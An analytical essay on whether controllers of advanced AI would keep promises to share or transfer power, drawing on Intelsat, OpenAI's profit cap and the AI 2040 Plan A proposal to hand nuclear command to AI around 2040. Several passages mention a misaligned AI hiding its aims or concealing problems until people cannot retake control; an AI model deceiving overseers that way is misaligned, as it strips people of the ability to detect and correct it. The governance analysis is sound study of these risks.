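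Someone who wanted the controller to keep power could appeal to *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a 2026 essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI) on the forum LessWrong. The essay disputes the saying that power corrupts. According to the essay, rulers have mostly done harm because they were competing for power, badly informed or short of resources. Many monarchs risked torture and death if they lost the throne, and Russian nobles often exploited their serfs most harshly when facing ruin. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would, on this view, have honest advice and nothing to fear, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. The essay adds that such a ruler would probably become kinder over decades or centuries, because most people care at least a little about others.

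The author gives a 90–99% chance of good or very good outcomes if one person gains secure control of superintelligence, and a 1–10% chance of very bad ones. These are personal estimates, and the author says there is little direct evidence for them because nobody has ever held such power. The author would prefer to slow AI development down and defends concentrated power only as less dangerous than giving many people AI that can invent new weapons. One commenter calls this wishful thinking and argues that a person who hurts others whenever it is slightly profitable is bad, and that removing the profit doesn't make them good. The author replies that rulers only need more empathy than sadism for the future to be good on average.

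The essay reverses a familiar reason for breaking a promise. Power changes the controller's values, as the sirens changed Ulysses's, but for the better. Yet a planner who believed this would have no reason to promise redistribution. On a scale where a good outcome is worth 100 and a very bad one 0, keeping power is worth between 81 and 98 to the cautious controller on the due date, and redistributing is worth 36. Planning to keep power would also have been better at the start, worth at least 90 against 64 for planning to redistribute. The planner's preference would therefore not have reversed, and the promise would have been insincere when it was made.

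Whether the cautious controller would keep power depends largely on how bad the worst cases are. The essay acknowledges that a truly cruel ruler could cause suffering on a vast scale, which many people would rate far below the 0 used in these examples. With a 10% chance of such a ruler, the controller would keep power only if that outcome scored above about −237. With a 1% chance, the limit is about −3,100. The essay's estimates are too rough to decide between these figures.

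The argument also applies poorly to the treaty because it concerns a ruler whose power is absolute and secure, while a US president faces elections, courts and eight allies with kill switches. To get the benefits the essay describes, the president would first have to remove these checks, and the author agrees that fighting for power makes people worse.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, has a different fear, that leaders will hold on to power because they may be put on trial for earlier decisions once they give it up. Here the leader's interests have changed, though their values may not have. There was nothing to prosecute when the planner signed, but by the due date the controller may have shut down rival projects, spied on foreign laboratories or taken risks with everyone's lives. In the example, someone who is neutral about risk scores redistributing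 power 15 points above keeping it. They would still keep it if the prospect of a trial lowered the value of redistributing by more than 15 points.

This fear of punishment is easier to plan for than a change of character. The treaty could grant a leader immunity for decisions disclosed to the other founders at the time, provided the handover took place. This would reward openness, but it would also protect some leaders who deserved punishment. The new government would also have its own commitment problem, because the leader would have to trust it not to withdraw the immunity later.

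Kokotajlo's worry and the essay both treat insecure rulers as dangerous, but they lead to opposite advice. The essay would make the ruler secure by making their power permanent. Immunity would make a ruler secure even after they gave up power, so insecurity alone can't justify keeping it.

A controller could also cite new information to justify a delay. Forethought's treaty makes this especially easy because it postpones the permanent terms so that people can learn more first, and the best source of advice may be an AGI that the controller runs. If that AGI recommended another ten years of American control, the other founders would need a way to check its reasoning. They could ask for access to the same system, or specify before the project begins which kinds of findings would justify a delay.

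### Why the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat

Forethought copied the two-stage structure from a case in which the stronger party did give up control. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat under interim agreements in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States began with about 60% of the votes and that its share could never fall below 50.5%. COMSAT, a private company the US government had set up for the purpose, managed the satellites. When the definitive agreements took effect in 1973, they capped the American share at 40% and took management away from COMSAT, with a transition period until 1979.

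The 1964 promise was more specific than Forethought's. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces its terms. Intelsat's governing committee had to submit a report recommending permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States had to convene a conference within three months of the report. The new arrangements had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect members' investments and let every party contribute to general policy.

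Even so, the legal obligation was weak, because governments agreed only to "seek to ensure" that the new terms took effect by January 1970. The interim terms remained in force until the new ones replaced them, so delay favoured the United States. The first conference opened in February 1969, but governments didn't settle the text until May 1971, after Japan and Australia had proposed a compromise. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) entered into force on 12 February 1973, three years late.

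The United States had reasons to go through with it anyway. Everyone had expected its technical lead to shrink, and American negotiators had accepted a weaker position later in return for control at the start. They had already won the argument they cared about most, which was over the type of satellite. The United States also needed other countries to permit ground stations and reserve radio frequencies, and any government could leave Intelsat on three months' notice.

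Prestige mattered too, because the United States had founded Intelsat partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War. A US negotiator recalled in an interview for the COMSAT History Project that by the time of the talks Intelsat had some 69 members, who wanted an international organisation, not one that the United States dominated. Refusing them would have damaged the goodwill that the United States had hoped to gain.

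So the United States didn't need much resolve to keep this promise, because control had become a burden and the country had fairly little to lose by giving it up. It's unclear how many of the same pressures would remain after AGI.

An intelligence explosion would probably increase the leader's advantage, and Forethought concedes that the United States might then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. Allies have more leverage today than they did in 1964, because the most advanced chips depend on companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands. But Forethought notes that this leverage could end once the United States has enough chips to build AGI. If AGI could then design and make its own chips, the allies would have little left to withhold.

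Leaving an AGI project would also be harder than leaving Intelsat. Intelsat gave its members free access to inventions and technical data, so they learned to build their own satellites, and regional systems later competed with it. An AGI project would have to guard its knowledge much more closely. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a reply on the report's behalf suggests that founders might receive only encrypted pieces of the weights. A country that left with one encrypted piece, after years without its own frontier AI, could hardly compete.

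The American willingness to give up votes after the main technical choice might carry over to AGI, because the United States could already have used its early influence to shape the rules that the AI follows. But if those rules were hard to change, the new voters would receive much less power than their share of the votes suggested.

The 2025 report leaves to later work the question of whether members could enforce their commitments once one of them had a decisive strategic advantage. The kill switches and divided weights would partly address this problem. If AI progress is slower, as the proposal's author now thinks more likely than before, the allies will still have chips, markets and talent to bargain with, and the promise could hold for much the same reasons Intelsat's did. The Intelsat precedent therefore applies best to cases where breaking the promise would do the least harm.

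Better drafting could help in the cases between these extremes. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report on legal tools for such agreements, points out that the prospect of radical change gives people a reason to make agreements in advance but also means that they know too little to write good ones. The 1964 agreement dealt with this problem by fixing a procedure and a few principles and leaving the details open, and an AGI treaty could do the same.

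The treaty could also change what happens if its members can't agree on new terms. For example, the American share could fall automatically to 40% at the deadline unless two-thirds of the votes extended the old terms. To keep its majority, the United States would need almost 15 points from other countries to reach two-thirds, which is nearly everything that the other founders hold. With a 40% share, it could still veto major decisions, but it would need a partner to make any others. As with any commitment that is easy to accept, the allies could treat an American refusal to include this rule as a warning.

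### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI promised to redistribute money rather than power. When it created a company to raise capital, OpenAI (2019) announced that its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and that everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, but said it might change the arrangement "as the world changes".

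According to press reports collected in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI later arranged for the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in under four years. It then dropped the cap. In a letter to employees (OpenAI 2025), chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the old structure had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He also wrote that making OpenAI's services widely available required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions.

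Altman's remark about many companies gives new information as the reason for the change, but that doesn't fully explain it. If competition keeps returns below the cap, the cap has no effect. It matters only if the company becomes enormously valuable, which is the case it was meant for. The company's need for capital explains more, because investors pay more for shares with uncapped returns. That need changed the company's interests, much as the controller's interests change after the allies have handed over their chips.

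In return, OpenAI's nonprofit would receive a stake then worth about $130 billion, with more to come if the company reached a certain valuation, and would keep control of the company, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone*. OpenAI had decided earlier that year to keep the nonprofit in control, after hearing from civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Taylor says that talks with the two attorneys general's offices led to several changes. The attorneys general allowed OpenAI to remove the cap, but they had the power to delay the restructuring until OpenAI satisfied them. Nobody would have that power over a US government that wanted to keep its 52% of an AGI project.

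## AI 2040: shared control, then a transfer to AI

A second superpower could supply some of the outside pressure that Forethought's treaty lacks. In *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, July 2026), Kokotajlo and five co-authors propose that the United States and China control advanced AI together for about a decade. They present the plan as a story that runs to 2040 and call it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to an interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), the authors see a 5–20% chance that something like it will happen.

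As with Forethought's treaty, applying risk functions and dynamic inconsistency to Plan A is our analysis, not the authors'.

### How two powers would share control

In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains the arrangement in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), speaking only for himself. The two governments would decide who receives new AI chips, trace existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies would still train and sell AI systems, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would hold the limit at about the level of the best human experts.

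Around 2040, once people were very certain that the AI systems were *aligned*, meaning that they reliably did what people wanted, governments would give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". A president would still run the country day to day, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Building superintelligence would be a separate step. It follows soon afterwards in the story, but Alexander thinks people should wait until 2100 if the aligned systems advise it.

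Other countries would have almost no vote. They would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. The transfer in 2040 would therefore take power from the two controllers without giving much of it to other governments, although it would protect those governments from attack.

Sharing control between the United States and China makes it harder for either to seize all of it. New American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's army, and new Chinese ones would be in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own data centres before its rival could capture them. But the threat of losing data centres doesn't help if both governments want to postpone the transfer to AI, because neither would then have a reason to punish the other.

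A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objected more generally that anyone able to carry out a plan that spreads power could instead carry out a similar plan that keeps it for themselves, and would have good reason to. One of Plan A's authors replied that there are degrees of concentration, and that several governments, some of them democratic, are much better than one dictator. That is a good reason to prefer two controllers to one, but it doesn't show that the two would ever give up control.

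Plan A also spreads some benefits long before 2040. Publishing AI research would let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and everyone could use the resulting systems. Americans would receive a dividend rising from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. If the controllers later broke their promise, people would lose much less than under a plan that shared nothing until the end.

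This generosity also makes joint control more attractive. If it raised the value of keeping control from 45 to more than 52 in the first example, a cautious planner would plan from the start to keep control. People who are already rich might not press for the transfer either, and they would have less leverage if they did, because only 8% of Americans would have jobs by 2036–37 and so few could threaten to strike.

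The critical essay adds that the inspection equipment could let governments read nearly everything people ask AI systems to do. Governments could drop the plan's privacy rules and keep the rest. In reply, one of the plan's authors argued that surveillance would probably be worse under most alternatives, and that Plan A would still work fairly well if much more AI use were private.

### The choice in 2040

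The figures from the first example can also describe this choice. If the worst dangers haven't passed by 2040, continued joint control is the safe option, worth 45, and transferring control to AI is the gamble, with a 0.6 chance of success. Each government would then plan in 2029 to make the transfer, but in 2040 would want to keep joint control. This reversal happens whenever the transfer's chance of success is between about 53% and 67%.

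Plan A requires far more confidence than that. If the transfer had a 95% chance of success, it would score 90, twice as much as keeping control. A cautious government that accepted the 95% estimate would not want to break its promise.

But a transfer to an aligned AI could still go badly, because governments could give it bad instructions. If they were 90% sure that the AI was aligned and, given that, 70% sure that their instructions were good, the chance of success would be 63%. The transfer would then score about 40, and they would prefer to keep control.

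A government might also say that it isn't yet certain enough that AI is aligned. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a capable but misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so no test may ever settle the matter. Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. That is a sensible safeguard, but it could let a government keep power without openly breaking its promise.

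Someone therefore has to decide when the evidence is good enough, and *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for such decisions. In the story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a mutual ban. The essay argues that governments would hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy without a better way to settle disputes. It also points out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, whereas experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous.

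One of the authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author thought open research and the threat of destroying data centres would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise the rest. Kokotajlo likewise compares the plan to the constant coordination between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, rather than to a treaty that two countries sign and then implement separately.

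This is a reasonable defence of making a deal in 2029 but a weaker defence of the promise about 2040, because muddling through leaves the existing controllers in charge. The wartime alliance also fell apart within a few years of victory, once its members had different aims.

Neither government is likely to put its missiles under an AI's control unless the other does the same. If each had an 80% chance of agreeing, and they decided independently, the chance that both would agree is only 64%. MacAskill and Hadshar multiply probabilities in this way to argue that a joint power grab is unlikely, but the same multiplication also makes it less likely that leaders will give up power together.

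The problem grows if other nuclear states must agree. Matolcsi (2026), in *Pause at least after unipolarity*, doubts that all nine nuclear powers would agree to the plan. Even if each independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance of all nine agreeing would be only 63%. Matolcsi expects the countries in the deal to use force, if necessary, against any that refuse to give up their nuclear weapons. The transfer would then begin with coercion, although the plan seems to promise a voluntary handover.

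Doubts about 2040 needn't stop a cautious government from signing in 2029. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, estimates a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out a ten-year version well, and a 20% chance if nobody slows down. If every other future is worth 0, the plan has an REU of about 90 and not slowing down has an REU of 4. Kokotajlo is less optimistic and puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%, but the plan would still have an REU of 72 if all the other outcomes were great.

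Planning to keep joint control scores 58.75 in the example, which is also far more than 4. The two governments would therefore have good reason to sign even if they never meant to make the transfer. Other countries could infer very little about what the two governments would do in 2040 from their willingness to share control in 2029.

### Why joint control may not be safe

Plan A's authors reject the assumption that keeping control is safe. Alexander describes three dangers of delay:

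- Agreements decay. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- Hidden computing gives cheats time to catch up. Inspectors might miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret military project using them would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that project began in 2029, the danger would become acute soon after 2040.
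- Hardware and algorithms improve. Eventually a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous AI, and inspectors couldn't find every such machine.

*Five counterintuitive insights* reports a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Its own author estimates about a 20% chance that a covert project will overtake the deal or be on course to do so. If the two risks were independent, the deal would have about a 40% chance of avoiding both.

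These figures cover the deal's first decade. Suppose that in 2040 the deal again has an even chance of collapsing within ten years, and that joint control is worth 45 if it lasts and 0 if it collapses. Keeping joint control for those ten years then scores 0.5² × 45 = 11.25. The transfer scores 36, so the cautious governments would make it. They would prefer to keep control only if the world after a collapse were worth more than 33.

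Even an 11% risk of such a collapse would lower the value of keeping control below 36, at which point the reversal disappears. If AI 2040 is right about the dangers of delay, a risk-averse controller has more reason to honour the promise than to break it.

Governments could also delay the transfer for a few years and use the time to make it more likely to succeed. At the same rate of decay, the deal has a 6.7% chance of collapsing in the first year. A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the transfer's chance of success from 60% to more than 64%. A five-year delay would have to raise that chance to more than 85%. A delay of more than about 7.4 years can't be worthwhile even if it makes success certain. Since the only outcomes here are 100 and 0, an expected-utility maximiser would set the same limits.

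The rate of decay is therefore central to the dispute between Plan A and Plan S, a complete halt to AI progress. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's authors, who advise preferring Plan S if the deal seems stable and more capable AI wouldn't help much with safety. They think that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade. In a discussion of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, one commenter calls handing power to AI in barely over a decade "indescribably abhorrent", and another replies that a ban on progress can't last for millennia. But people who object to the handover could want a ban for only another thirty years, and the authors' estimates are too rough to rule out one lasting that long.

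Matolcsi wants much more time than Plan A allows, partly so that the public can consent. Five or ten years is about two election cycles, and Matolcsi agrees with the researcher Richard Ngo that most people couldn't understand and consent to such a change so quickly. Matolcsi would rather let one or two generations grow up with limited help from AI and leave later steps to them, and thinks that if they never feel ready to build superintelligence, perhaps they shouldn't build it.

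The controllers can also affect the rate of decay. Alexander notes that completely stopping improvements in chips and algorithms could require measures that seem authoritarian. A government that wanted to keep power could adopt these measures, make joint control safe again, and argue that the transfer was no longer urgent. Other countries might see expanding surveillance in the late 2030s as a sign that a government was doing this.

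### AI as a commitment device

AI might make a promise more reliable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that it could allow institutions to hold to their terms for very long periods. Human institutions often drift because their members die, retire or reinterpret the rules, and a new president may never have adopted the plan. Software doesn't age in the same way, and its owners could store many identical copies of an AI and compare them regularly, so that a system enforcing an agreement in 2140 would still have the same instructions as in 2040.

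Identical instructions wouldn't settle every dispute. An agreement to prevent "attacks" might not specify whether a new technology counts as a weapon, so the AI would have to interpret the agreement. Copies also wouldn't help if a government could switch them all off. Matolcsi argues that stability requires AI systems with enough military power that no country could disable them or leave the deal.

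An AI with that much power could enforce the agreement after 2040, but it can't make the two governments install it. The reversal happens just before they would install it, while they still control the missiles. To bind themselves, they would need a weaker enforcer in place earlier, before they learned whether the worst dangers had passed.

AI systems might serve as such an enforcer during Plan A's pause in the mid-2030s, because they would by then match the best human experts. Governments could use them to operate the locks on weapons or data centres and to release control once agreed tests had been passed. But governments would have to trust these systems several years before AI would be considered trustworthy enough for the main transfer under the plan.

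Matolcsi thinks that giving AI systems a narrow job requires less trust in them. If a large group of AI systems were about as wise and well-meaning as the average person who now builds AI at a company, Matolcsi thinks they might keep the peace quite well under suitable checks. Matolcsi would be much more afraid to let them decide whether to build superintelligence and what it should value. This distinction is useful because keeping a specific promise is closer to keeping the peace than to deciding the future of humanity.

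But an AI that kept the peace would also make delay less dangerous. Matolcsi welcomes this, because it would allow a pause of perhaps centuries before superintelligence. However, the two governments could also use the same technology to make their joint control last. AI could enforce a handover or prevent one, depending on its instructions, and under Plan A the United States and China would have most of the influence over those instructions.

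### Keeping a promise that turns out to be a mistake

A stronger enforcer makes a bad plan harder to correct. Plan A is designed to keep progress reversible until 2040, through preparations to destroy new data centres if the deal breaks down. Giving AI final authority over the most serious uses of force would remove much of that protection.

This loss matters a great deal to a cautious controller. Suppose people could take control back if the transfer went wrong, and had a 50% chance of noticing in time to return to joint control, which is worth 45. The transfer would then have a 0.8 chance of yielding at least 45 and a 0.6 chance of yielding 100. Its REU would be 0.8² × 45 + 0.6² × 55 = 48.6, compared with 36 if nobody could undo it. The governments would choose this transfer over keeping control without being forced to. A chance of about 37% of noticing in time would be enough.

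Governments could also misuse the power to take control back. They might end a successful transfer because of a false alarm or because they missed being in charge. If they ended more than about 10% of successful transfers, a cautious planner would again prefer to keep control. But a reversible transfer would still be better than a permanent one unless they ended about 40% of them. In this example, it makes sense to accept some risk of a broken promise to keep the ability to correct a mistake.

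Noticing the mistake and then acting on it would be hard. A misaligned AI might conceal the problem, as Kokotajlo fears, and if it had the military power that Matolcsi describes, people couldn't take back control by force. Being able to correct mistakes would help much more if the AI was aligned but had bad instructions, since it might then accept new ones. People therefore need very strong evidence that the AI is aligned before the transfer, but they can leave more of its instructions open to change.

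Those instructions could include a procedure for amending them. For example, the AI might accept a change only if a large majority of countries voted for it twice, several years apart. This would stop one government from cancelling the agreement in a crisis but still let people correct a lasting mistake. The voting shares would matter a great deal, because an AI that enforced the agreement for centuries could preserve the small say most countries had at the start.

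Those countries would have little leverage by 2040. In Alexander's account, including them isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. But in 2029 the two powers would still need chip factories in Taiwan and sites for their data centres in Canada and Mongolia. Taiwan, Canada and Mongolia could ask for a fair amendment procedure before they agreed to take part.
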